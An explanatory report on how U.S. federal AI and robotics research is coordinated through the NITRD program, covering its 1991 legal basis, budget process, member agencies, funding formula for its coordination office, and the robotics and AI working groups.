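# How the United States coordinates federal AI and robotics research: the NITRD program, its working groups and the mission agencies

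## Why federal AI and robotics research is spread over many agencies

Many U.S. federal departments and agencies fund research on artificial intelligence and robotics, and none is in charge of all of it. The Department of Defense funds it for military use, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for medicine, NASA for space flight, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) for farms and forests. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it to advance the science itself. A 1991 law created what is now the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which has no research appropriation of its own. Through NITRD, these agencies compare their computing research, report it to Congress in one document, and sometimes plan it together.

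There is no central pot of federal research money either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), a report by the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. Each agency draws up its own research budget, mostly to serve its own task, and the national total is whatever comes out when somebody adds the budgets together. (The Department of Defense has also used a second name, the Department of War, since an executive order of September 2025, and NITRD's latest annual report uses only the newer name.)

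### What "robotics" and "autonomous systems" cover

Federal documents tend not to separate "robotics", "autonomous systems" and "intelligent systems" clearly. NITRD's annual report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), puts them under a single heading, Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems (IRAS). That section covers robots for manufacturing, logistics, transportation and defense, as well as robots that help people at work and at home. It gives no one-line definition of a robot or of autonomy, but its examples make the usage fairly clear. Robotics means machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically, such as a robot that works beside a person or performs precise surgery. An autonomous system chooses its next action without moment-by-moment human control, and it need not have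 arms or hands. Examples include automated transportation and drones that inspect bridges and pipelines. "Intelligent" refers to the software inside, which perceives, plans and learns.

The headings overlap. AI has a separate heading, which covers methods of perception, learning, planning and reasoning, whether or not they are used in a physical machine. Another heading covers cyber-physical systems, which are networked systems whose built-in sensors, processors and motors interact with the physical world. Industrial control systems are a typical example. Exoskeletons come under human-computer interaction. A project to give a robot hand a sense of touch could plausibly go under any of three headings, and the agency that funds it has to pick one.

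### How the money moves

The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and takes the name of the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026. Budget preparation starts more than a year earlier, and two White House offices shape it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews, revises and approves the agencies' budget requests. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President on science and leads the coordination of science policy across agencies. OSTP is small, with a budget of about $8 million and an estimated 33 full-time positions in fiscal 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing with OSTP director Michael Kratsios.

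Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, describes the White House part of the cycle in four steps.

1. OSTP asks agencies for their research priorities, and groups drawn from several agencies work out who is responsible for what in the areas they share. OSTP and OMB then issue a joint memorandum on priorities. The one for fiscal 2027 came out in September 2025, as Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) reported.
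2. Agencies write their budget proposals. OSTP gives advice along the way, most of it to agencies with large research budgets and to programs that cross agency lines, but it does not review the proposals before they go to OMB.
3. Agencies negotiate with OMB over amounts and programs, while OSTP comments on how well the proposals fit the President's priorities.
4. The President, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

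OSTP can therefore give its views at every step, but it sets none of the funding amounts. This affects all of NITRD's work because OSTP leads the coordination.

The President's budget request is due in Congress on the first Monday of February, though the fiscal 2027 request arrived on April 3, 2026, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). Congress may ignore the request, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* calls it "a set of recommendations". The money comes from 12 regular appropriations bills, nine of which typically fund the agencies that do most federal research. Defense has its own bill. NIH gets most of its money from the bill for labor, health and education, USDA from the agriculture bill, and the Department of Energy from the energy and water bill. NASA and NSF share a bill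 with the departments of Commerce and Justice. The subcommittee for that bill can weigh NASA's robotics research against NSF's, but separate subcommittees review research on orchard robots and Army robots.

For fiscal 2026, the President asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress instead gave it $8.8 billion, 3 percent less than the year before and more than twice the request. Any figure that an agency labels "request" is a proposal, and sometimes a poor guide to what the agency later receives.

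Congress also often passes spending bills late. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reported on September 1, 2026, that none of the 12 bills for fiscal 2027 had cleared Congress. Both chambers had instead passed a stopgap law (a continuing resolution) to run through December 11. It holds NASA at its fiscal 2026 level of $24.4 billion, although the President had asked for $18.8 billion. The two sides were still negotiating in November, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a page by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts.

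An appropriation gives an agency "budget authority", which is legal permission to commit money. Agencies commit research money in three main ways. Grants support projects that researchers, usually at universities, have proposed. Contracts buy work that the agency has specified, often from companies. The rest of the money pays for the government's own laboratories, such as the Army Research Laboratory or those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress often puts research in the same account as quite different activities, so a reader may not be able to tell from the law how much of an account is for research, let alone robotics research.

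### Mission agencies and the National Science Foundation

The Congressional Research Service found that most federal research supports the missions of the agencies that fund it. In fiscal 2024, the latest year with actual figures in its report, the government spent about $202 billion on research and development. The Department of Defense accounted for half of that, NIH for 23 percent and NSF for less than 4 percent. These shares somewhat understate NSF's role in research, because the total combines basic research with the development of new products and processes, which is expensive and which NSF mostly leaves to others.

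A mission agency funds research to serve its own task. NSF is the main federal research funder that is not a mission agency. Congress founded it in 1950 to "promote the progress of science", among other purposes, and it supports basic research across the nonmedical sciences and engineering. Its role in computing is larger than its overall share of federal research funding suggests. In fiscal 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences, according to the House Science Committee.

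Mission agencies, unlike NSF, have to justify research by what their own users will need. They fund both basic and applied research, so that distinction does not fully separate them from NSF. OMB defines basic research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge, possibly with broad applications in mind, and applied research as work directed at a specific practical aim. The Department of Defense has a large basic research budget, from which the President's 2027 request would cut $3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

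### One problem, several funders

A robot hand holding something fragile must sense contact, notice when the object starts to slip, and press hard enough to hold it without crushing it. The core problem is the same for a surgical robot handling living tissue, a harvesting robot picking a ripe peach, a repair arm in orbit gripping a satellite's thin insulation, and a bomb disposal robot holding a detonator. These examples are illustrative, but the National Science and Technology Council similarly lists precision surgery, space exploration and military operations together as places where robots must cope with complex and uncertain conditions.

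Beyond that core, the jobs have little in common. The surgical tool has to survive sterilization and satisfy a medical regulator. The peach picker has to be cheap and fast, but it can occasionally bruise a peach. A robot hand in orbit is hard to reach if a finger jams. The bomb robot needs a dependable radio link, and its owner has to be prepared to lose it. NSF might pay a university group to work out how any hand could judge friction by touch, with no particular application in mind.

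Funding these efforts separately has some advantages. A program manager at USDA knows growers, and will see early on that a robotic hand that costs as much as a tractor is no use to them. Separate funders can also try different approaches. If the Army backs cameras and NIH backs pressure sensors, one approach can fail without ending work on the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)*, a memo based on experience in government, mostly criticizes agencies for not cooperating, yet it counts "strategic redundancy" among the benefits of a divided system. Agencies can also use results from research that other agencies funded. CSIS gives the example of the atomic clock, a technology important to defense that came out of atomic physics research supported by NSF and NIST, though one selected success is little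 evidence of how often such transfers happen.

Having several funders also gives a field some protection when one agency's research budget is cut, but this protection is limited because several agencies can face cuts at once. The President's 2026 budget request, for example, would have cut research at four of the five largest research funders, and the fifth, Defense, would have gained only because of a one-time supplement.

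The same independence carries risks, since two agencies may pay for nearly the same sensor without knowing it. The U.S. Code directs one interagency working group, whose members include the heads of NSF, NASA and the Department of Defense, to see that agencies' activities complement each other and, "as appropriate", do not duplicate each other. The qualifier seems sensible because a second attempt at a hard problem may be worth paying for if it is deliberate.

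Gaps are harder to spot than duplication because there is no project to point to. A large shared library of touch recordings might help all the gripping projects but be urgent for none, so each agency could reasonably leave it to the others. Agencies also need common standards. If each one tests robot hands in its own way, NASA can't tell whether the Army's hand would suit it without retesting it. NIST exists partly to prevent this, and the agencies list common tests for robot safety and performance among their aims under the robotics heading.

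### Four strengths of coordination

"Coordination" can mean anything from a monthly phone call to a joint budget. Four strengths of it are worth keeping apart.

1. Exchanging information. Program managers meet and tell each other what they are funding. The USDA manager learns that the Army has already tried a certain sensor. Nobody is obliged to change anything.
2. Common reporting. Agencies count their spending under shared headings, so that Congress and the White House can see a total for robotics. A total may point to an overlap or a gap, if the agencies have counted in the same way.
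3. Joint plans. Agencies agree on what the field needs and who will do which part. An agency can still drop its part when its own budget comes up short.
4. Pooled money or central direction. Agencies pay into one call for research proposals, or somebody above them has the power to tell them what to fund. Here an agency gives up some of its say over its own money.

Most of the bodies that coordinate this research are under the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton created in 1993 to coordinate science policy across the executive branch. The NSTC is formally a cabinet-level body, but Blevins writes that it rarely meets with the President or cabinet members present, and that OSTP staff do the work with agency staff in committees, subcommittees and working groups. NITRD's governing committee is one of those subcommittees. The NSTC gets no appropriation and relies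 on contributions from the agencies it coordinates, so it is poorly placed to give them orders. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members typically come from industry, universities and research institutions, provides outside advice and carries out the reviews of NITRD that the law requires. OMB comes closest to being a central authority, since it can change an agency's budget before Congress sees it.

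Agencies have reasons to prefer weaker forms of coordination. A Federation of American Scientists memo quotes a former colleague as saying that "Agencies will do anything to protect their ability to make an independent decision", and argues that interagency groups therefore tend to settle on whatever disturbs each member least. Thin staffing makes coordination harder. In one case the memo describes, the Department of Health and Human Services had a single expert on nearly eight years of talks with the European Union about sharing health data. The expert died near the end, the department named no successor, and the talks collapsed.

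Money is the other obstacle. The executive branch expects its agencies to take a single position on the budget, so an interagency group that finds a gap can't easily say that filling it would take funds the President hasn't requested. According to the memo, such a group often recommends something that costs the government nothing, whether or not it would solve the problem.

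## The law, the committee and the office behind NITRD

The *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991* is NITRD's legal basis. Several federal agencies were already funding research on supercomputers and networks, and Congress concluded that "improved long-term interagency coordination, cooperation, and planning" would make their programs more effective. The act set up a joint program called High Performance Computing and Communications but left the money with the agencies. It also provided for a National Research and Education Network to link research institutions, schools, government and industry in every state. The internet was not yet a commercial or popular service.

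### From supercomputers to computing in general

Congress has amended the act several times, mostly to keep up with the technology. By 1998 the internet had overtaken the planned network. Congress passed the Next Generation Internet Research Act that year, which deleted the program's duties to oversee the network and authorized research on faster internet technology. But the section about the old network stayed in the U.S. Code until 2017.

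The America COMPETES Act of 2007 matters more for how NITRD works today. It required the director of OSTP to establish "program component areas", the budget categories under which agencies report their computing research. Agencies had used such categories since the 1990s, according to PCAST's *Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2024), so Congress was mostly making an existing practice compulsory. The act also required the annual report to show each agency's funding in each category, and required an outside advisory committee to evaluate the program at least every two years.

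The American Innovation and Competitiveness Act of 2017 gave NITRD its present legal name, which the White House had used since its fiscal 2002 budget, according to NITRD's testimony (2001). The act also broadened the program's subject from "high-performance computing" to "networking and information technology" and added research on big data, on how people interact with computers, and on cyber-physical systems. It required agencies to write strategic plans for the program and lengthened the interval between outside reviews from two years to three. A 2014 act, listed in NITRD's history of its legislation, requires a cybersecurity research plan every four years, and a 2022 law added the protection of sensitive research data on university computers.

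The current act contains neither the word "robot" nor the term "artificial intelligence". Its closest term is "cyber-physical systems", whose definition fits robots reasonably well. Robotics has its own heading in NITRD's annual report because the OSTP director can choose the headings, and a future director could merge it into another one without asking Congress. AI's position is somewhat more secure because Congress later passed a separate law for it, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. NITRD's annual report also serves as the report that law requires.

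### What the current law requires

The U.S. Code now divides the main duties like this:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Director of OSTP | Set the program's goals and priorities, establish the budget categories, provide for coordination between agencies, and send Congress an annual report along with the President's budget request |
| Each agency in the program | Tell OMB which of its computing activities belong to the program and how much money it is requesting for each |
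| OMB | Review those reports in light of the program's goals, and state in the President's budget how much of each agency's request belongs to the program |
| Agency heads, working through the NSTC | Write and carry out strategic plans with objectives, a schedule and measures of progress, and reassess the budget categories from time to time |
| Outside advisory committee | Evaluate the program and report to Congress at least once every three fiscal years |

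PCAST has served as the advisory committee since 2005, and NITRD still described it in that role in May 2026. PCAST's review dates the requirement for such a committee to 1998, but that seems too late because the 1991 act already called for one.

The act also assigns specific jobs to some agencies. NSF must provide advanced computing for all the sciences, and NIST must develop benchmark tests and standards. NASA must do computing research, with an emphasis on aerospace, earth and space sciences, and remote exploration. The act gives no such assignment to Defense, NIH or USDA. In 2017 Congress replaced USDA with the Department of Justice on the list of departments whose work the annual report must cover. USDA still reports its spending, and the OSTP director can add agencies to the list. The act doesn't cover computer systems that process classified information unless an agency head decides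 otherwise. This exemption presumably matters most to Defense and the intelligence agencies.

The annual report has fallen badly behind schedule. The National Science and Technology Council published the fiscal 2006 report in February 2005, the month when the President's request is due. A December 2024 newsletter listed the fiscal 2025 report as a new release (NITRD, 2024), more than two months after that fiscal year had begun. The fiscal 2026 report came out in May 2026, seven months into the fiscal year, a year after the request it describes and a month after the President had sent Congress the next one. A report that late is of little use to anyone deciding that year's budget, but the act sets no penalty for lateness.

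The act mentions neither the NITRD Subcommittee nor the National Coordination Office. The executive branch created both to carry out the law, so a president could probably reorganize or replace them without new legislation.

### The NITRD Subcommittee

The NSTC's NITRD Subcommittee manages the program. It consists of representatives from the member agencies, OSTP and OMB, and meets three times a year. The director of the National Coordination Office co-chairs it with someone OSTP picks from a member agency. In 2024 the agency co-chair came from NSF's computing directorate.

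Sources list different parent committees for the subcommittee because its parent has changed. In 2005 it was under the NSTC's Committee on Technology. PCAST in 2024 and NITRD in May 2026 both listed it under the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise.

PCAST calls the representatives "senior", but their rank varies widely. According to NITRD's April 2024 list, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, sent the director of its information office. NASA sent its chief science data officer, and the Department of Homeland Security sent a program manager. All three know the research, but none runs an agency, so they still have to persuade their superiors when the subcommittee agrees on something.

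OMB's two representatives on that list were budget examiners from its Energy Branch. The Department of Energy funds a lot of computing research, but Defense and NIH each reported more for fiscal 2024. PCAST criticized the National Coordination Office for having too little contact with the relevant OMB examiners, who are best placed to turn a shared priority into a budget figure.

### Members and other participants

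Under NITRD's membership terms, any agency that does computing research, or is interested in doing so, can take part in the coordination activities without becoming a member. Members also get a seat on the subcommittee, help choose the budget categories, review the annual report and strategic plans, and approve the National Coordination Office's budget. In return, they must report their spending every year, send people to the working groups for the categories in which they report spending, and help pay for the office. More than 80 agencies take part in some way, but only about two dozen are members.

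In the act, a "participating agency" is one whose work the annual report must cover, but NITRD uses "participating" for any agency that takes part, whether or not it is a member.

PCAST gives the number of members as 25 in one place, based on NITRD's annual report of November 2023, and as 24 in another, based on NITRD's website a year later. An agency may have left in between. The April 2024 list of representatives also comes to 24, not counting OSTP and OMB. That count uses "agency" loosely. NIST and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration each count as one, although both belong to the Department of Commerce, and the Army, the Navy and the Air Force are also counted separately.

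The spending table in the latest annual report from the National Science and Technology Council also has 24 rows, but they don't match the 2024 list. For instance, the table combines the research of the three military services in one row and has a row for USDA, which had no representative on the list. Since the report doesn't separate members from other participants, the number of members in late 2026 is unclear.

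The membership rules may not be very strict either. Only members can supply the co-chairs of working groups, yet NITRD's list of co-chairs from about the same period includes a USDA official as one of the two leaders of the Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems working group. Either USDA had joined in the meantime or nobody enforced the rule.

### The National Coordination Office

The National Coordination Office (NCO) does the daily work. PCAST counted 17 staff there in late 2024, including program managers, technical coordinators and financial analysts. They arrange meetings, help the working groups write plans, maintain the website and compile the annual report. The director of OSTP appoints the NCO's director, who belongs to the OSTP staff but, under the membership terms, must come from a member agency. The job was not always full-time; the first director, Donald Lindberg, held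 it from 1992 to 1995 while also running the National Library of Medicine, according to NITRD's *Donald A.B. Lindberg*.

The office has no appropriation. The subcommittee sets its budget and the members pay for it, under a formula that NITRD has made public. Each member pays in proportion to its average reported computing research spending over the past five years, or over fewer years if it hasn't reported for that long, and nobody pays less than $25,000:

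payment = NCO budget × (agency's five-year average ÷ sum of all members' five-year averages)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the office needs $4 million and has only three members. Agency A has averaged $1,500 million a year. Agency B reported $300 million, $400 million, $500 million, $600 million and $650 million, an average of $490 million. Agency C has averaged $10 million. The averages add up to $2,000 million, so A pays 75 percent of the budget, or $3 million, and B pays 24.5 percent, or $980,000. C's share is 0.5 percent, or $20,000, so C pays the $25,000 minimum instead. The published formula does not specify what happens to the extra $5,000.

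Averaging over five years keeps the bills steady. If B's spending fell from $650 million to $200 million the next year and nothing changed for A and C, B's average would drop only to $470 million and its payment to about $949,000. Because payments depend on each agency's share of spending, a cut in computing research at every agency would not by itself shrink the office, though the members could still decide to shrink it because they approve its budget.

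Agencies decide for themselves which research to report, and those that report more spending pay more toward the office, which in theory gives them a reason to report less. The effect is probably small because the bills are small. Even if the office cost $10 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of the $11.2 billion that agencies reported for fiscal 2024. The bill does not seem to have deterred NIH, which reports a great deal, partly because it searches its own projects so thoroughly for anything that fits a NITRD category.

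### The director's post since 2024

In December 2024 the director, Craig Schlenoff, told the subcommittee that he was leaving to return to NIST, where he had managed a program on measurement for manufacturing robots (NITRD, *Dr. Craig Schlenoff*). His deputy, Kirk Dohne, became acting director and signed the January 2025 newsletter in that role (NITRD, 2025). Dohne had also come from NIST and had been deputy only since October 22 (NITRD, 2024).

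Wikipedia's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development* dates the end of Dohne's term as director to June 2025, but this is unconfirmed, and the article also dates the start of the term to October 2024, when he was still the deputy. In mid-June 2026 the office's page on NITRD's site listed no director. The annual report of May 2026 lists the chair and the executive director of the NSTC, Michael Kratsios and Lisa Friedersdorf, but neither a director of the office nor the co-chairs of the subcommittee. The post may be vacant, or somebody may hold it without much public notice. If it is vacant, the subcommittee probably lacks one of its two co-chairs, and OSTP has lost its most direct link to the agencies' research managers.

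There is no sign of a wider reorganization. NITRD had the same parent committee in May 2026 as in 2024, and the office had much the same duties. PCAST's figure of 17 staff is two years old, and there seems to be no newer one.

### What NITRD cannot do

NITRD cannot move money from one agency to another, approve or reject a grant, or make an agency follow a plan. The act requires the OSTP director to "encourage and monitor" the agencies' efforts to put enough resources into the strategic plans. The program must "encourage" agencies to support large, long-term research, but the agencies choose the projects. Agency heads must "develop and implement" the strategic plans, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. OMB must consider the program's goals when it reviews the agencies' computing requests, but it can give other priorities more weight.

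Suppose NSF and the Army agree that robotics needs a shared library of touch recordings, but each thinks the other should pay for it. The subcommittee can put the question on its agenda, and its co-chairs can press both sides. If neither agrees to pay, OMB and Congress decide, because nobody within NITRD can settle the dispute.

The main argument for this design is that agencies take part because they give up so little control. NITRD had 13 members in June 2008, according to its *About Us* (2008), and now has nearly twice as many. Agencies told PCAST that they were broadly satisfied with the coordination and that their payments to the office were worthwhile. If NITRD could redirect the money that agencies report to it, they would have a good reason to report less, and they could easily do so because they decide which spending counts. Giving NITRD more power might therefore leave it with less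 information about federal research.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Membership may have grown mainly because computing spread into every agency's work, and it is easy to be satisfied with something that costs so little. But given the incentives, the point about reporting seems right to me, and it would apply to any central body that depended on the agencies for its information.

The design is weakest when agreement is hard to reach or there is no time for it. In the summer of 2024, a research institute ran an exercise for NITRD in which officials from across the government practiced using a proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve, a pool of computing resources for emergencies. One of the three main findings NITRD reported was that a lack of proper legal authority would be a major obstacle in a crisis. Research planning is less urgent, so the finding applies to it only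 in part.

Slow agreement also hampers ordinary planning. PCAST blamed the "inherent inertia of the interagency process" for budget categories that reflected the information technology of a decade earlier, and suspected that agencies were reluctant to disturb their record-keeping. It recommended that the National Coordination Office use "its statutory authority" to redraw the categories from scratch. But the office has no statutory authority, and the act gives the power to establish categories to the director of OSTP. In practice the director shares the work with the member agencies, including any that would rather leave the categories alone. The director could settle the categories without the agencies' consent, unlike a dispute over money.

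## How the interagency working groups operate

The NITRD Subcommittee meets only three times a year, so most contact between agencies happens in its interagency working groups. Each group brings together program managers and other specialists in one area of research, such as robotics, privacy or supercomputing. There were 11 groups in late 2024. By November 24, 2026, NITRD's *Coordination Areas* web page listed only one, the group for AI.

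### How a group starts and who joins

The subcommittee creates, reorganizes or closes groups at the request of member agencies or the administration, according to NITRD. The AI group originated with the administration, when a federal plan for AI research recommended such a group in October 2016. OSTP and the Select Committee on AI, then a new body within the NSTC, approved it on June 27, 2018, as NITRD announced at the time. Approval took 20 months, although the group needed no new law or appropriation. OSTP and the subcommittee's co-chairs then recruited two people to lead it, a division director from NSF and a program manager from IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

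Joining is much quicker, because NITRD's membership terms already require members to send people, and they allow other agencies to take part. Co-chairs come from the agencies and rotate. The National Coordination Office provides a technical coordinator, who may have other duties. For example, the robotics group's coordinator, Faisal D'Souza, was also executive secretary of the NSTC's subcommittee on machine learning and AI.

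### What happens at the meetings

The working groups hold monthly coordination meetings and annual planning meetings, according to the National Science and Technology Council's annual report, *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (November 2024). NAIIO is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, a White House office that shared the report with NITRD. At the monthly meetings, representatives tell each other what they are funding and planning, hear invited speakers, and work on any document or workshop the group is preparing.

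Suppose, for example, that a USDA program manager tells the robotics group she is drafting a call for proposals on picking soft fruit. The Army's representative mentions a grip sensor that failed in wet conditions, and NSF's representative has just funded two university teams working on slip detection. The USDA manager could drop the sensor from her call, invite the two teams to apply, ask NSF to share the cost, or publish the call unchanged.

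The groups' products are easier to document than their conversations.

- Workshops. In July 2024 the digital health group held a workshop, for federal staff only, on using large language models in health. It released a report on January 21, 2025, according to NITRD (2025).
- Inventories. NITRD has published a directory of federal AI research programs and a list of federally supported testbeds, which are facilities where researchers can try out AI systems.
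- Strategic plans. The big data group's plan came out in November 2024 and a national privacy research strategy in January 2025. These documents take a long time. The public consultation for the 2023 update of the AI research plan began in February 2022, 15 months before the update appeared.
- Shared calls for proposals. A working group has no money to award, so one or more agencies must issue the call. The digital health group's entry in the 2024 report, for example, includes a joint NIH and NSF program on computing for health, and the most important calls in robotics came from the National Robotics Initiative.

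PCAST thought that updating plans and progress reports every three years was too slow both for the technology and for an annual budget.

### The 11 groups of late 2024, and how groups end

The subcommittee's list of working groups has changed a good deal. *The Networking and Information Technology R&D Program* (Biegel, 2017), a presentation by the National Coordination Office's director at the time, listed 14 groups in July 2017. Eight of them were still on the list under the same names in November 2024. The last column of this table compares the two lists.

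| Working group, November 2024 | Subject | On the 2017 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence R&D | AI methods, testing and safety | Yes |
| Big Data | Analysis of large and varied data sets | Yes |
| Computing-Enabled Networked Physical Systems | Automated vehicles, smart power grids and similar systems | Probably, as Cyber Physical Systems |
| Cyber Security and Information Assurance | Protection of computers, networks and data | Yes |
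| Digital Health R&D | Technology for screening, monitoring, diagnosis and treatment | Probably, as Health IT |
| High End Computing | Supercomputers and their software | Yes |
| Information Integrity R&D | Detection of manipulated information and study of its harms | No |
| Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems | Robots and other machines that act with some independence | Yes |
| Large Scale Networking | Future computer networks and cloud computing | Yes |
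| Privacy R&D | Privacy in the collection and use of data | Yes |
| Wireless Spectrum R&D | Sharing and efficient use of radio frequencies | Yes |

The groups only partly match NITRD's 12 budget categories. The digital health and information integrity groups had no category of their own, and four categories, including education and human-computer interaction, had no working group. The supercomputing group covered two categories.

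NITRD reviews the groups every year against the administration's priorities, and a group can end with little public notice. The information integrity group was in the November 2024 annual report, but by January 2025 NITRD's website no longer listed it, without explanation. Agencies may keep cooperating after a group ends. Video and image analytics had its own working group in 2017, and by 2024 it had become a forum of seven agencies that the annual report listed among the AI group's activities.

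### Fast-track committees and communities of practice

A fast-track action committee is a temporary working group for an urgent task. The subcommittee had two in late 2024, both prompted by outside advice. It set up one in April 2024, after a National Academies report on digital twins, to write a research plan for these computer models, which each track a particular physical object or system. The other began in May 2024, three months after PCAST recommended a national research plan for making cyber-physical systems, such as power grids, more resilient.

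The subcommittee created these committees quickly, but the plans seem to have taken longer. Both committees still had co-chairs on a list from March 2025 (NITRD), and NITRD's news page has no announcement of either plan between November 2024 and June 2025, when its entries stop. A third committee, on digital assets, was on NITRD's list from around mid-2024 but was no longer listed by November.

Communities of practice do much the same work as working groups, but they involve more people from outside government and focus on sharing good practice. There were three in late 2024. Two of them, the Joint Engineering Team and a group on the software that links distributed computers, belonged to the networking group and held regular public meetings. The third, on software quality, had been a working group until NITRD converted it, and NITRD planned to open some of its meetings to the public. The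 working groups' own meetings appear to be closed to the public.

### The robotics group

The Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems working group (the robotics group) grew out of the National Robotics Initiative of 2011, a joint funding program. NITRD says the group was formed in 2017, but PCAST's 2024 review puts "FY2022" (which began in October 2021) beside the group's name.

The group must have begun before the date PCAST gives, because Biegel's presentation listed it in July 2017. It may also be slightly older than NITRD's date suggests. The white paper *Next Generation Robotics* welcomed a new NITRD working group for a budget category called Robotics and Intelligent Systems, and PCAST treats that name as one used before 2016. The white paper links the new group to a review of NITRD that had called for more attention to robotics.

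PCAST doesn't explain its date, which may refer to a later reorganization or to a change in how NITRD's annual reports presented the robotics group. PCAST also dates the AI group to fiscal 2020, more than a year after its approval in June 2018, so the two dates may have the same cause. 2017 is a much safer date for the founding of the robotics group.

#### Members and leaders

NITRD counts 28 participating agencies. The 2024 annual report lists 29 if every named office is counted, with the Navy and the Office of Naval Research as separate entries. Eighteen of the 29 belong to the Department of Defense, including six parts of the Army and five of the Air Force and Space Force, so the group's interests are less varied than a reader might expect from 28 agencies. The civilian participants include NASA, NIH, NSF, NIST, USDA's National Institute of Food and Agriculture, the Department of Homeland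 Security and the Federal Aviation Administration.

However, none of the leaders came from the Department of Defense. Around mid-2024 the co-chairs were Steven Thomson of USDA and Juan Wachs of NSF. By March 2025 Cang Ye had replaced Wachs as NSF's co-chair, and Marvin Cheng had joined from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards.

#### Aims and output

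The group has five stated priorities:

1. safe and efficient teamwork between people and robots
2. robots that can sense, plan, learn and act in complex and uncertain situations
3. more investment in robotics research and in the use of robots
4. robots that help to protect critical infrastructure and respond to disasters
5. tests and standards for the responsible and safe use of robots, along with wider participation in robotics.

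The first two are research problems that nearly every member has. The third is an aim the group can't carry out because it has no say over any agency's budget.

For fiscal 2025 the National Science and Technology Council listed eight coordination activities under the robotics group:

| Activity | Federal participants |
|---|---|
| Safety standards for drones, including the safety of workers near them | Homeland Security, Interior, Federal Aviation Administration, NASA, NIOSH, NIST |
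| Terminology, safety and performance standards for exoskeletons | Homeland Security, Defense, NIH, NIOSH, NIST, Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Safety standards for mobile robots and for robots that work beside people | NIOSH, NIST |
| Standard terms for human-robot interaction | Army Research Laboratory, NASA, NIST |
| Reliable autonomous technology for space missions | NASA, National Reconnaissance Office, Space Force |
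| An alliance with a robotics trade association | NIOSH, Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Robots for search and rescue underground | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NIOSH |
| Annual meetings with industry on automation in mines | NIOSH |

Half of these eight projects concern standards, and NIOSH takes part in six of the eight. Standards are a natural subject for such a group because they cost each agency little and don't require any agency to give up a research program. They can also save agencies from repeating each other's tests. Few of the projects are robotics research proper. The clearest example is the search and rescue project, which builds on work with DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore tunnels and caves.

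The group's own contribution is also hard to judge. Most of the standards work takes place in outside bodies such as ASTM International and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, where NIST and NIOSH could have met anyway. The group's web page lists its priorities and leaders but no plans, workshops or reports.

### The AI group

The AI group has a longer public record, but sources differ on when it began. Biegel listed an AI working group in July 2017 under the NSTC's machine learning and AI subcommittee. The June 2018 decision created a group within NITRD that reported to both that subcommittee and NITRD's own subcommittee. It is unclear why PCAST dates the group to fiscal 2020.

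According to a presentation by OSTP (2019), the Select Committee sat at the top, the machine learning and AI subcommittee carried out its decisions, and the working group supplied the experts. This put the working group close to the subcommittee's members, who were senior officials with authority over AI research budgets. The robotics group doesn't seem to have had this advantage.

The working group's main job has been the federal AI research plan. OSTP requested public comments on the 2016 plan in September 2018. According to the Select Committee on AI's *AI Select Committee Update Report* (2018), the committee discussed a summary of the responses that November, and the working group was to draft the new version and a way to track how agencies carried it out. The group also worked on the 2023 update and on a progress report for 2020 to 2024. In 2019 it held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity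 and took part in another on AI and radio spectrum.

On April 29, 2025, the National Coordination Office asked for comments on how to rewrite the 2023 plan for the new administration. NITRD posted 332 responses in June. An earlier request for comments on the White House's AI Action Plan had drawn 10,068. In October 2026, the group's page still listed no new research plan, and these two consultations were its most recent activities.

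By then NITRD had renamed the group the Super Intelligence R&D working group, though the *Coordination Areas* page still used the old name in November. It has 32 participating agencies and four co-chairs, from the Department of Energy, NASA, NSF and NIST. The page still gives 2018 as its starting date, so this appears to be the same group. An earlier version of the page described the group as carrying out tasks for the Select Committee and the machine learning and AI subcommittee, but the new version mentions neither.

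The 2024 annual report credits the AI group with many coordination activities, including the National AI Research Institutes, which several agencies fund together, and an IARPA and NIST project on detecting hidden sabotage in AI systems. But the list includes the research institutes twice in nearly the same words, and some entries involve only one department. It seems to be a collection of what agencies sent in more than a record of what the group brought about.

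### Has a meeting changed what an agency funded?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a working group meeting leading an agency to fund something different. This is a serious gap because the program's purpose is to change agencies' research. Biegel's presentation described NITRD's method as "influencing IT R&D funded by federal agencies" to turn separate efforts into joint ones.

Two entries in the 2024 annual report come fairly close. One, under the AI group, is a National Academies study of the uses and limits of large AI models in science. NASA, NSF and two parts of the Department of Energy jointly funded it, and perhaps none would have paid for it alone. The other, under the supercomputing group, is a pilot that lets NIH's own scientists use an NSF-supported computing center in Texas. The report doesn't explain how either project began. The ideas could have come up at a monthly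 meeting, or just as easily in a phone call between two officials who already knew each other.

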